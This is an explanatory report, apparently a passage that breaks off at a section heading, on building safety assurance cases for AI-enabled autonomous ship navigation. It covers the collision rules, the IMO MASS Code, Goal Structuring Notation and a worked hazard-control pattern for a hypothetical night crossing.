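# Safety assurance case patterns for AI-enabled autonomous ship navigation

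## Ships that steer themselves and the argument that they are safe

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for international shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can operate to some degree without human action. The term covers a cargo ship whose officers let a computer steer on open water, a vessel that an operator controls from an office ashore, and a ship with nobody on board. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) mentions early projects including the Finnish car ferry *Falco* and the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship meant to replace some 40,000 truck journeys a year in Norway. Crewless ships are still few, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports a growing number of successful trials. In *MASS Momentum*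 (2026), Kei, a vice president at the classification society ABS, writes that the industry's attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and certify that ships meet them.

Developers of autonomous ships hope for lower costs and fewer accidents. The usual argument for fewer accidents is that human error causes more than 75% of maritime accidents, but that figure leaves out the accidents people prevented. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* that people are good at handling messy, changing situations and that replacing them has proved harder than the industry expected. So a developer has to show that an autonomous ship is safe before it has any operating record.

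### A crossing at night

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical encounter as its example. A crewless coastal cargo ship heads north at night at 10 knots (10 nautical miles, or 18.5 kilometres, an hour). The ship is at least 500 gross tonnage, the size at which IMO's new code for autonomous ships begins to apply (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). An operator supervises it from a remote operations centre, a shore site from which people monitor or control ships. A motor boat less than 12 metres long approaches from starboard, the ship's right-hand side, heading west at 10 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they will reach the same point at the same time.

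Because the speeds are equal and the courses cross at right angles, the boat stays 45 degrees off the ship's starboard bow as they approach. The gap closes at about 14 knots, which leaves eight and a half minutes before they collide at 2 nautical miles apart and a little over four at 1 nautical mile.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a 2023 paper on who is responsible for harm that AI causes, describes an imagined collision involving a crewless vessel. A shore operator sees the collision coming, but the link to the vessel drops. The vessel's AI-based collision avoidance takes over and fails to pass on the right commands. The other ship's crew expect the vessel to follow navigation rules, but it doesn't, and several of them die.

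### From sensors to rudder

An autonomous navigation system steers a ship without continuous human commands. Løvoll and colleagues, of the classification society DNV and the Norwegian university NTNU, divide it into three functions, each feeding the next.

The first is the situational awareness system. It combines data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors into a world model, which is a digital list of what is around the ship, where each object is, and how fast and in which direction it is moving. In the example, the radar may return a faint echo to the north-east while a camera picks up a white light on the same bearing. The software has to recognise that both come from one object. A tracker then follows that object over time, smooths out jitter in the measurements and estimates its course and speed. Another part of the system monitors the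 ship itself, including its engine and steering.

The collision avoidance system then combines the world model with the voyage plan and the electronic chart, and projects everything forward to find how close the boat will come. If that is too close, the system changes the plan locally, for example by adding a turn to starboard and a later return to the original track. Motion control turns the new track into rudder and engine commands. The ship moves, the sensors measure the changed scene, and the cycle starts again. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe the same loop for all kinds of autonomous systems as sense, understand, decide and act.

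Errors early in this chain affect the later steps. If the motor boat is missing from the world model, even a flawless collision avoidance system will hold course straight at it. Smaller errors also matter. When Løvoll and colleagues added random noise to the other ship's position in a simulator, the ships passed closer together on average and their own ship made more course changes.

### Where the AI is

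AI can be used for either of the first two functions, and it is hard to avoid in situational awareness. A camera image is a grid of numbers, and nobody has found satisfactory hand-written rules for picking out a small boat in that grid against shore lights, spray and moonlight. Developers instead train a neural network on many labelled images until its answers match the labels.

Collision avoidance, by contrast, can be built with or without machine learning. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) draws on research into hand-written rules, model predictive control and reinforcement learning. Model predictive control involves no learning. The software simulates a set of candidate manoeuvres a few minutes ahead, scores each for risk and rule-following, takes the best, and repeats the process shortly afterwards. In reinforcement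 learning, the software learns a policy by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good outcomes. The system that Løvoll and colleagues tested uses model predictive control. A ship can therefore be "AI-enabled" because of its lookout alone, and anyone judging its safety needs to know which parts are learned.

The usual way of checking safety-critical software does not work for learned components. Engineers normally write down what the software must do, refine that into detailed specifications, and then write code that reviewers can trace back to the requirements. For example, an alarm that sounds when an approaching object's bearing stays steady takes only a few lines of code, and a reviewer can read them and test each branch. With machine learning, as McDermid and colleagues put it, the objectives are "not directly defined". Developers supply examples, and training sets the network's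 internal numbers, often millions of them. No single number stands for "motor boat". The code that runs the network just does arithmetic, and it can all be correct even when the network fails to detect a motor boat.

More testing is not enough either. Løvoll and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to cover enough situations with data from real operations alone, and they think the problem is worse at sea than on the road because ships and their equipment are often one of a kind.

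### The rules the ship has to follow

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972, known as the COLREGs, govern how vessels behave towards one another. They apply to all vessels, crewed or not, on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. In its guidance on the look-out duty, the U.S. Coast Guard lists unmanned craft among the vessels that must comply, and stresses that the watching and listening matter, whoever does them. Five rules determine the cargo ship's duties towards the motor boat, and their wording is in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

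Under Rule 5, every vessel must at all times keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means that suit the conditions. A ship without people aboard has to do this with cameras, microphones and radar.

Under Rule 7, there is a risk of collision if the other vessel's compass bearing does not appreciably change, as is the case with the motor boat. If in doubt, the vessel must assume the risk exists, and it must not make assumptions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information. This warning applies to a small boat at night because its lights may reveal little until it is close. Under Rule 22, a boat of this size needs a white light visible at 2 nautical miles, but its red and green sidelights, which show which way it is pointing, need only be visible at 1 mile. A camera may therefore be unable to make out the red light until about four minutes before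 the collision.

Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Here that is the cargo ship. Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action" to keep well clear. Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed should be made in ample time, be large enough to be readily apparent to the other vessel, and result in passing at a safe distance, so the cargo ship should avoid a series of small alterations.

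The rules attach no numbers to these words, and the Coast Guard's guidance is explicit that the rules define no particular safe speed or passing distance. The geometry of the example shows how much room for judgment this leaves. Suppose the ship turns to starboard to pass behind the boat, and the boat keeps its course and speed. Because the two speeds are equal, the closest distance between them is the range at the moment of the turn multiplied by the sine of half the angle turned.

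| Turn to starboard | Closest distance if the ship turns at 2 nautical miles | Closest distance if it turns at 1 nautical mile |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 320 m | 160 m |
| 30° | 960 m | 480 m |
| 60° | 1,850 m | 930 m |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the turn as instantaneous. Even so, it is not obvious which of the six manoeuvres comply. A ten-degree turn at 2 miles is early, but the boat's skipper might not notice it in the dark. A sixty-degree turn at 1 mile is unmistakable and leaves a wide gap, but by then the skipper has spent four minutes wondering whether anyone on the ship has seen the boat. Under Rule 17 the boat should at first hold its course and speed, but its skipper may act alone once it becomes clear that the ship is not giving way. If the ship delays its turn, the skipper might therefore turn into the water the ship is about to enter.

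Seafarers fill these gaps with experience, and courts sometimes fill them afterwards, but software needs a threshold in advance, and whoever sets it for an autonomous ship has to justify it. Løvoll and colleagues counted any course change above 10 degrees as an "apparent" manoeuvre and called the figure "somewhat arbitrary". The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) treats the missing definitions as a major obstacle to verifying that algorithms follow the rules. It also cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, so human judgement is an imperfect benchmark.

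### What an assurance case is

The defence is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) names three elements: the claim, the evidence, and the argument that explains why the evidence is enough for the claim. For the crossing encounter, part of the case might argue that the ship keeps clear of small boats crossing at night in its permitted waters because the world model includes each boat early enough, the collision avoidance system chooses a compliant manoeuvre whenever the world model is right, and motion control carries out the manoeuvre. Detection tests, simulations and sea trials would support these three reasons. Writing the argument down allows critics to challenge it, for instance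 by asking what happens when the world model is slightly wrong.

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that detailed regulations and inspections were not making operators examine how a whole installation could fail, and recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator. This became law in 1992. Nuclear and chemical plants had already used a similar approach, and the railways and the military also adopted safety cases.

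Rushby explains that traditional assurance draws on past accidents. Investigators study them, authorities set practices to prevent a repeat, and companies document that they followed those practices. This works well for building codes and can work for software. Writing in 2015, Rushby noted that no serious airliner incident had been traced to software that failed to meet its requirements. The guideline for that software, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical code. But rules based on past experience are weakest where a system is least like its predecessors, and a crewless ship with a learned lookout is very unlike them. Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, makes this point for shipping, where regulators are moving from prescriptive rules to goals that a designer may meet in different ways. A safety case is one way to show that a goal has been met. Molloy,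 who works at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, adds that the maritime sector's unfamiliarity with this approach has delayed approvals even for trials.

An assurance case can support a claim well but cannot prove it mathematically, so some doubt remains. The people who write it are also prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

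For ships, the division of labour follows from the approval process in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The "Submitter", the company seeking approval, assembles the risk assessment, the test plan and the justification that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. It would therefore naturally write the safety case, though much of the evidence will have to come from the suppliers of the sensors and software. The "Administration", the maritime authority of the country whose flag the ship flies, reviews the case and makes the final decision. It can authorise a recognised organisation, typically a classification society, to issue the safety certificate, and a third party may verify the tests. The master, the human captain, stays responsible for the ship throughout, whether on board or ashore.

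### One ship, many ships

A safety case covers one ship in one setting, whereas a pattern is a reusable argument structure with blanks and choices that an author settles for each system. McDermid and colleagues publish such patterns. One includes the claim that the operating context of an autonomous system, whose name is left blank, "completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation". To use it for the cargo ship, an author fills in the ship's name, then has to describe its waters, traffic and weather and give reasons to think the description is complete.

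Safety case patterns are attractive because so many ships are built as one-offs. A pattern lets engineers work out carefully, once, what a sound argument needs and then reuse it. The evidence is harder to reuse. If the owner puts the same navigation system on a second ship with different cameras and a busier route, the new safety case can start from the same pattern, but the first ship's detection tests count only as far as the cameras, waters and software match.

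## Choosing the top claim and meeting the rules

A pattern leaves the top claim blank, and what the author writes there determines what every claim below it has to prove. "The cargo ship is safe" is too vague for any evidence to count against it, because it doesn't specify who is safe, in which waters or compared with what. Safety engineers usually make the claim definite by stating that the ship is as safe as a conventional one, that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or that it never breaks certain constraints.

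### As safe as a conventional ship

Society already accepts the risks of conventional shipping, so a developer who claims parity with it does not have to defend a tolerable number of deaths, but parity is hard to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that conventional coastal cargo ships have one serious collision per 100 ship-years. If collisions happen at random, a fleet with exactly that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 300 ship-years without one. Ten crewless ships would therefore have to sail for 30 years without a serious collision before their record alone showed, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 470 ship-years. By then the developer will have changed the software many times, so the early years may no longer count as evidence.

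The human side of the comparison is also hard to measure. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a European Maritime Safety Agency figure that human action played a part in 54.2% of the casualties and incidents investigated in the EU and the wider European Economic Area from 2015 to 2024. That is well below the usual 75%, which shows how much the share depends on what an analyst counts as human error. Both figures give the share of accidents in which people played a part, but the comparison requires knowing how many crossing encounters crews handle for each one they get wrong. Accident databases can't supply that number because they don't record successful encounters.

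Equal collision rates would not show equal safety either. Gezer and colleagues point out that removing the crew may prevent some accidents but make others worse, because nobody is aboard to contain the damage. However, a crewless ship also has no crew aboard who could be killed.

An author also has to decide whether parity applies to the total risk or to each hazard separately. French railway engineers have long applied it to the total risk, under a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which allows a new system to be worse in one respect if it is better in others. An autonomous cargo ship might be much better than a tired officer at avoiding tankers, which are easy to see on radar, but worse at noticing small boats. Its total risk could then fall while the risk to people in small boats rose. A safety case that claims parity should therefore claim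 it separately for each group of people the ship puts at risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A safety case that claims to meet this standard needs to list the hazards, the precautions the designers considered for each, and the reason they rejected any precaution.

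Suppose the owner is considering a thermal camera, which detects small boats by their heat and would cost £200,000 over the ship's life. Assume a collision with a small boat kills two people, preventing a death is worth £2 million, and the camera halves the chance of such a collision. If that chance is 1 in 20 over the ship's life, the camera's benefit is £100,000. The cost is twice the benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the owner should probably buy the camera. If the chance is 1 in 500, the benefit is £4,000 and the owner can reasonably refuse. The answer depends on the collision rate, which nobody knows.

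This wording still has an advantage over parity, because it requires the developer to keep improving the ship after it has matched a conventional one. But an early autonomous ship could have every available precaution and still be more dangerous than a crewed one, so the claim also needs an upper limit on risk.

### Constraints never to be broken

The third kind of claim rules out particular events, for example "the ship never passes within 500 metres of another vessel in open water". Software can check such a constraint continuously, and crews and designers can use it to turn vague duties into definite manoeuvres. In the night crossing, with the same geometry as before, the ship would meet the 500-metre limit by turning about 16 degrees at 2 nautical miles or about 31 degrees at 1 nautical mile.

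Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a controller respects its constraints. Control barrier functions, for instance, restrict each command so that the ship stays within a set of safe states. But the proof covers only a model of the encounter, so it does not protect the motor boat if the lookout has missed it. The boat's skipper can also break the constraint by steering at the ship, so the author must state what the claim assumes about other vessels. Constraints can also conflict in a narrow channel, where the ship may be unable to keep both 500 metres from the boat and a safe distance from the rocks, so the author must say which takes priority.

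Gezer and colleagues object that constraint methods ignore how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Their route planner instead puts a hard limit on estimated risk. A Bayesian network, a model that links factors through probabilities, estimates how severe the consequences of a collision or grounding might be at each point on a possible route. The planner gives each severity level a weight between 0 and 1 and averages the weights by probability. For example, if it assigns a 97% chance to no harm (weight 0), 2% to minor harm (0.2) and 1% to severe harm (1), the collision score is 0.014. If the grounding score is 0.05, the combined score is 1 − (0.986 × 0.95), or about 0.063. With a limit of 0.06, the planner would reject that stretch of route however safe the rest was.

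Gezer and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated harbour entry. It lets a developer claim that the ship never accepts more than a set amount of estimated risk. However, the limit is a design choice, and the probabilities are degrees of belief that rest partly on the designers' judgement. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not represent uncertainty about that judgement. A case that relies on the limit needs separate evidence that the scores match what happens at sea.

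### What the MASS Code requires

The rules now favour the first wording for most cargo ships. IMO adopted the voluntary MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships on which autonomous or remote operation makes the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover high-speed cargo craft or warships. Warship developers have to satisfy a defence regulator instead.

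The Code's basic test is whether the ship reaches the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The word "expected" suggests a comparison with what the rules demand of a conventional ship, which an author can look up, rather than with the accident record of real ones. The approval process supports this reading, since the Submitter lists every departure from existing rules in a regulatory gap analysis and explains why the alternative is equivalent. For example, the Submitter would have to show that cameras and microphones satisfy the look-out duty in Rule 5 of the COLREGs.

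IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes the first two parts of the Code as prescriptive and the third as goal-based, which leaves the method to the designer. The goal of the navigation chapter, in the third part, is to provide for safe navigation. Under that goal, the chapter sets functional requirements, such as having a means to take action in accordance with the COLREGs, and under those, "expected performances". For collision avoidance, any change of course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits, and any action should follow from an assessment of the risk and not create another situation of "intolerable risk".

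None of this supplies the missing numbers, and the Code's definition of intolerable risk as risk that is "neither negligible nor tolerable" is circular. The Submitter therefore has to propose evaluation criteria and agree them with the Administration. An author should do this early, because a detection test designed before the pass mark is agreed may prove useless.

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap. The Code does not explicitly require a safety case, but its documents contain most of what a safety case needs.

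| Step | Main documents from the Submitter | Use in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, high-level risk assessment, draft approval basis | Context for the top claim |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and machines, regulatory gap analysis, test plan | Hazards, supporting claims and the evidence planned for each |
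| Testing, simulation and other verification | Test reports linked to the design documents and the plan | Evidence |
| Final approval | Final design documents, summary of the equivalence justifications | The main argument |
| Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change | Revisions |

Simulation can supply part of the evidence, but under the Code it should not replace full-scale testing. An Administration can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship start operating during its tests, for a limited period and in a limited area.

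The risk assessment can cover the whole ship or individual functions. It has to address cyber incidents and software failures as well as familiar dangers such as fire, and it has to consider events that affect several systems at once. Heavy rain, for example, could degrade the cargo ship's radar and cameras together, so the author cannot count them as two independent safeguards without evidence. Under the Code, designers should eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest with independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk. The methods suggested in its footnotes include IEC 61508, a standard that grades safety functions by integrity level.

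An author who copied the Code's paragraph on the purpose of the risk assessment into the top claim would leave out the people whom a crewless ship is most likely to kill. The paragraph mentions "persons on board, the environment, and the safety of the MASS", but not the people in the motor boat. IMO is very unlikely to have meant to exclude them, because the Code's definition of a hazard covers any threat to human life and other chapters mention other ships.

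The ship also needs an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limits, including its waters, traffic, weather and connection to shore. If it leaves the envelope, it has to enter a fallback state, a lower-risk condition planned in advance.

IMO's earlier review of its rules sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy. The Code instead uses modes of operation, which can change during a voyage. Each mode is defined by whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The cargo ship might navigate autonomously along the coast, with an operator supervising from shore, and switch to remote control near port. Its certificate would list who or what performs and supervises each function in each phase. The top claim has to hold in every approved mode and during switches between modes.

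### A claim for the cargo ship

With these requirements in mind, the collision part of the cargo ship's case could start from a claim like this:

> In every approved operating mode within its operational envelope, the ship complies with the COLREGs and poses no greater collision risk to people on board, people on other vessels or the environment than a conventional cargo ship is expected to pose on the same route. If it leaves the envelope, it enters a fallback state without creating intolerable risk.

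COLREG compliance appears separately because a ship could have fewer collisions than its crewed equivalents and still break the rules that other skippers rely on. With the last sentence included, the author cannot excuse every difficult situation by saying that it lay outside the envelope. The other two wordings can still be used lower in the safety case. A minimum passing distance can support the claim about collisions, and a record of rejected precautions can show that the designers did not stop at parity with crewed ships just because it was convenient.

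The claim would need approval from only one Administration, but another might not accept it. If the owner moves the ship to another country's flag, the certificate ceases to be valid, and the new Administration must satisfy itself that the ship complies. It could ask for different evaluation criteria.

A binding code should reduce such differences, but IMO does not plan to adopt one until 1 July 2030 or bring it into force until 1 January 2032. At the May session several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. In the meantime, IMO wants to learn from ships operating under the voluntary code, in what it calls an experience-building phase. IMO ran out of time in May to design that phase, so it left the task, along with a reporting template and a data repository, to the December 2026 session. It had announced no outcome from that session by 5 December.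 If the repository collects encounters as well as accidents, it could provide some of the baseline that a claim of parity lacks.

### The European proposal for AI standards

The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) is a draft proposal to IMO for performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment, made on behalf of all 27 member states and the Commission. The standards would apply only where an AI failure could endanger people, property or the marine environment.

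In the proposal, the Commission argues that IMO's framework for autonomous ships "will not provide sufficient procedures" for judging whether such AI is dependable, secure against attack, transparent and open to human supervision. It adds that without common criteria, the bodies that approve equipment must either turn applicants away or each apply their own tests. The draft predates the Code's adoption, but the criticism still largely applies to the final text. The Code's software chapter applies the same principles to learned and hand-written code. It requires software to be reliable and explainable, but sets no accuracy levels and does not explain how to judge whether training data represent the waters where the ship sails.

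The proposed standards would cover risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and record-keeping. These closely match the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act affects ships' equipment indirectly, because the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it sets technical specifications under the EU's marine equipment directive. Equipment makers therefore face European AI requirements whether or not IMO acts, and a global standard would save them from having to meet different national and regional ones.

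IMO does not appear to have taken up the proposal so far. The Commission planned for IMO's navigation sub-committee to work on the standards in 2027 and 2028. In May the IMO committee confirmed that sub-committee's agenda for 2026 and 2027, and there is no new work on AI in the passage recording the decision. The Commission's published document is dated 29 July 2026, two months after the session it was written for.

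### Fixed standards or a case for each ship

A safety case is a way to show that AI-enabled equipment is safe when there are no standards for it, so the European Commission goes too far in arguing that nobody can show this. But the Commission is right that case-by-case approval depends heavily on the reviewer. Two Administrations could reach opposite decisions from the same neural network and test results, and a small maritime authority may have nobody who can question a supplier's claims about training data.

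A fixed standard makes such decisions more consistent, and a manufacturer can test a product once for many ships. But for lookout systems based on machine learning, there is little experience to show what to test. For example, a standard might require a camera system to detect 99% of small boats in a set of test images. If the set contained few unlit boats close to shore, a product could pass while missing most of them. Once the test was public, suppliers would also have a reason to train their systems for it.

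The proposed standards might not even cover the part of the cargo ship that most needs them. They concern bridge and radio equipment that SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires ships to carry. That equipment includes radar, but a camera-based lookout might qualify only as part of an integrated navigation system.

Standards are most useful for components, but the ship as a whole still needs a safety case. A certificate showing that a camera system detects boats to a set standard could replace pages of argument about that camera. It could not show that the cargo ship's cameras are high enough to see over its containers, or that the collision avoidance system works safely when the cameras miss a boat. If the IMO does adopt a standard, authors should use it as evidence for a lower-level claim and still check that the test conditions match those in the ship's waters.

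DNV, a classification society, launched class notations for autonomous ships in 2025. A notation on a ship's class certificate shows that the ship meets an additional set of the society's rules. The Commission cites DNV's notations as an example of approval bodies devising their own criteria. According to Gezer and colleagues, DNV's 2024 guidelines aim for safety comparable to or better than that of crewed ships, which is the same comparison the MASS Code uses. DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 covers the assurance of AI-enabled systems in any industry. A notation would be useful evidence in the cargo ship's safety case, but the Administration would still have to decide whether the ship as a whole meets the Code.

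## What a reusable pattern contains and how to fill one in

The cargo ship's top claim covers every operating mode, every kind of encounter and everyone nearby, so no single test can support it. The author has to break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support, and reviewers need to see how the pieces connect. Authors usually show this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of shapes and arrows that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes GSN as the most widely adopted notation for assurance cases. Authors draw patterns in the same notation, with a few extra symbols.

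### Reading a GSN diagram

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules and defines six shapes. It comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Example for the night crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence | The world model includes the motor boat before it is 1.5 nautical miles away |
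| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argument over day and night |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Daylight detection trial report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition or document that fixes the scope | Operational envelope, issue 3 |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author relies on without support | The motor boat shows its white light |
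| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or strategy | At 1.5 nautical miles there is still time to choose a turn |

Two kinds of arrow connect the shapes. SupportedBy arrows have solid heads and run from a claim down to whatever supports it, opposite to the direction of the reasoning. InContextOf arrows have hollow heads and run from a goal or strategy to the context, assumption or justification beside it. A reader can check a diagram by starting at the top and asking at each level whether the upper claim could still be false if everything below it were true.

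A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it. If the author attaches the operational envelope to the top goal, every claim below it is also limited to that envelope. A justification applies only to the shape it is attached to.

Misusing the shapes can hide a weak point. For example, the strategy "argument over independent sensors" contains the claim that the sensors are independent, but a strategy has no evidence of its own, so nobody has to support that claim. For the cargo ship, it may be false in heavy rain. SCSC advises using a strategy only to describe the reasoning and putting every claim in a goal. Authors also sometimes attach a test report as context when it should be a solution. The report then looks like background, and a reviewer may not check whether it supports the claim.

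### Turning a diagram into a pattern

Four additions to GSN turn an argument about one system into a pattern for many. The table also includes the hollow diamond because patterns rely on it heavily. This ordinary GSN symbol marks a goal or strategy that still lacks its supporting argument.

| Feature | How GSN draws it | Word in the outlines below |
|---|---|---|
| Blank to fill | Curly brackets around the words and a small triangle under the shape | { } |
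| Repetition | Solid ball on the arrow, usually with the number of copies | REPEAT |
| Optional branch | Hollow ball on the arrow | OPTIONAL |
| Choice | Solid diamond with a label such as "1 of 3" | CHOOSE |
| Part left undeveloped | Hollow diamond under the shape | UNDEVELOPED |

An unlabelled solid ball means one or more copies under SCSC's rules, but zero or more in *Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report (Denney and Pai, 2015). Under the NASA report's definition, an empty hazard list would satisfy a pattern that repeats a claim for each hazard.

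The software design pattern in Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* lets an author choose whether to support a safety requirement with evidence at the current level of design, pass it down to the next, more detailed level, or do both. The argument repeats at each level until evidence supports every requirement. This suits hand-written collision avoidance software. A trained neural network has no readable lower level of design to pass a requirement to, and York's AMLAS patterns deal with learned components separately.

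A pattern also needs written notes, because the drawing does not show when to use it. SCSC lists twelve headings:

- name, intent and motivation, which cover what the pattern is for and why someone wrote it
- structure (the drawing itself), participants (what each element does) and collaboration (how the elements work together)
- applicability, the circumstances in which the pattern is valid and the information it needs
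- consequences, the work that remains after the author has filled it in
- implementation, the order of work and the known pitfalls
- examples, known uses and related patterns

Applicability and consequences matter most to a reviewer. The applicability note helps keep authors from using a pattern for a system it does not fit, and the consequences note helps keep a half-finished argument from looking complete.

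### A hazard-control pattern

Hawkins and Kelly's high-level pattern has one claim for each hazard and, below it, one claim for each way the software could contribute to that hazard. The outline below adapts this structure to a ship and adds the operational envelope and a choice of ways to control a hazard. Indentation replaces the arrows.

```
G1 Goal: {navigation system} controls each hazard
         within {operational envelope}
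   C1 Context: {description and version of navigation system}
   C2 Context: {operational envelope}
   C3 Context: {hazard list}
   A1 Assumption: {hazard list} is complete
   S1 Strategy: argument over each hazard in {hazard list}
      REPEAT for each hazard
      G2 Goal: {navigation system} controls {hazard}
         C4 Context: "controls" means {measurable limit}
         J1 Justification: {reason for the limit}
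         G3 Goal: {list of causes} covers every way
                  {hazard} can arise
            UNDEVELOPED
         CHOOSE at least 1 of 3
         G4 Goal: {function} stays within {measurable limit}
            Sn1 Solution: {evidence}
         G5 Goal: {independent safeguard} corrects {function}
                  when it fails
            Sn2 Solution: {evidence}
         G6 Goal: {monitor} detects {hazard} in time
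                  to enter {fallback state}
            Sn3 Solution: {evidence}
         OPTIONAL
         G7 Goal: {shore operator} corrects {hazard}
                  within {time available}
            UNDEVELOPED
```

The pattern applies to a ship that already has a written envelope, a hazard list and limits that its Administration accepts. It does not help find hazards. Its consequences are that someone still has to show that the hazard list and the causes of each hazard are complete, and that the shore operator has the abilities claimed in G7. If the case includes an argument elsewhere that the hazard list is complete, the author should replace assumption A1 with a link to that argument, as Hawkins and Kelly recommend.

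The choice below G3 depends on that claim, which would be easy to skip. If the system can miss a boat for a reason nobody listed, tests against the listed causes prove little. Hawkins and Kelly call the equivalent claim in their pattern crucial.

### Filling it in for the night crossing

The author first needs a measurable limit for each hazard. For the crossing, the limits follow from the geometry. If the ship could turn 30 degrees to starboard instantly, it would pass 500 metres from the boat by turning when the boat is 1.04 nautical miles away. If in practice the turn takes a minute, the result is roughly that of an instant turn made half a minute later, by which time the gap has closed by 0.12 nautical miles. The ship therefore has to begin its turn by about 1.16 nautical miles, which the author might round up to 1.2. If the world model includes the boat by 1.5 nautical miles, the collision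 avoidance system has about 75 seconds to choose a turn.

Suppose the builder has so far run daylight detection trials and simulated crossings in which the world model was always right. The table shows how the author might fill in the pattern for three hazards, using illustrative numbers.

| Part of the pattern | Missing boat | Poor turn | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The world model leaves out the boat | The collision avoidance system turns too late or too little | Heavy rain weakens radar and cameras together |
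| Measurable limit | Boat in the world model, with course and speed, by 1.5 nautical miles on 99% of approaches | One starboard turn of at least 30°, begun by 1.2 nautical miles | Ship begins to slow within 30 seconds of the sensors losing their rated range |
| Choice taken | G4: situational awareness system | G4: collision avoidance system. G5: a separate program that checks each planned turn | G6: a monitor that measures sensor range |
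| Choices rejected | G5 and G6: nothing else on the ship would notice the boat | G6: by the time a monitor saw a late turn, a fallback would be late too | G4 and G5: the ship has no sensor that works well enough in heavy rain |
| Shore operator (G7) | Not used: the operator sees the same camera pictures | Not used: 75 seconds is too short to rely on | Used |
| Evidence in hand | Daylight detection trials | Simulations with a perfect world model | None |
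| Evidence missing | Night trials with small boats; analysis of causes | Simulations with errors in the world model; turning trials at sea; tests of the checking program; analysis of causes | Trials of the monitor in rain; proof that slowing reduces the risk; operator trials; analysis of causes |

Written out in full, the argument for the missing boat looks like this:

```
G2.1 Goal: navigation system v4.2 controls the hazard
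           "the world model leaves out the boat"
   C4.1 Context: "controls" means that the world model includes
        the boat, with course and speed, by 1.5 nautical miles
        on 99% of approaches
   J1.1 Justification: this leaves 75 seconds to choose a turn
   G3.1 Goal: a missed camera detection, a lost radar echo and
        a failure to match the two cover every way the hazard
        can arise
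      UNDEVELOPED
   G4.1 Goal: the situational awareness system stays within
        the limit
      S2.1 Strategy: argument over day and night
         G8.1 Goal: it stays within the limit by day
            Sn1.1 Solution: daylight detection trial report
         G9.1 Goal: it stays within the limit by night
            UNDEVELOPED
   G5, G6 and G7: not used, for the reasons in the table
```

The author should leave G9.1 undeveloped and not attach a solution called "night trial report", because a solution refers to evidence that exists. To show a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, the builder would need 299 independent night approaches with no misses.

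The gap at G9.1 leaves G4.1 without adequate support, so G2.1 fails, and so does G1, because it covers every hazard. The author can wait for the night trials or limit the envelope to daylight. A daylight envelope would make this part of the argument easier, but the ship would then have to be in port, under remote control or in a fallback state by dusk.

When the hazard list is long, the author does not have to draw a separate copy of the pattern for each hazard. SCSC allows a finished case to contain one drawing with blanks and a table of values like the one above, provided the drawing has no undeveloped parts and the table settles every choice and option. The crossing table does not yet meet these requirements.

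### Two published template sets

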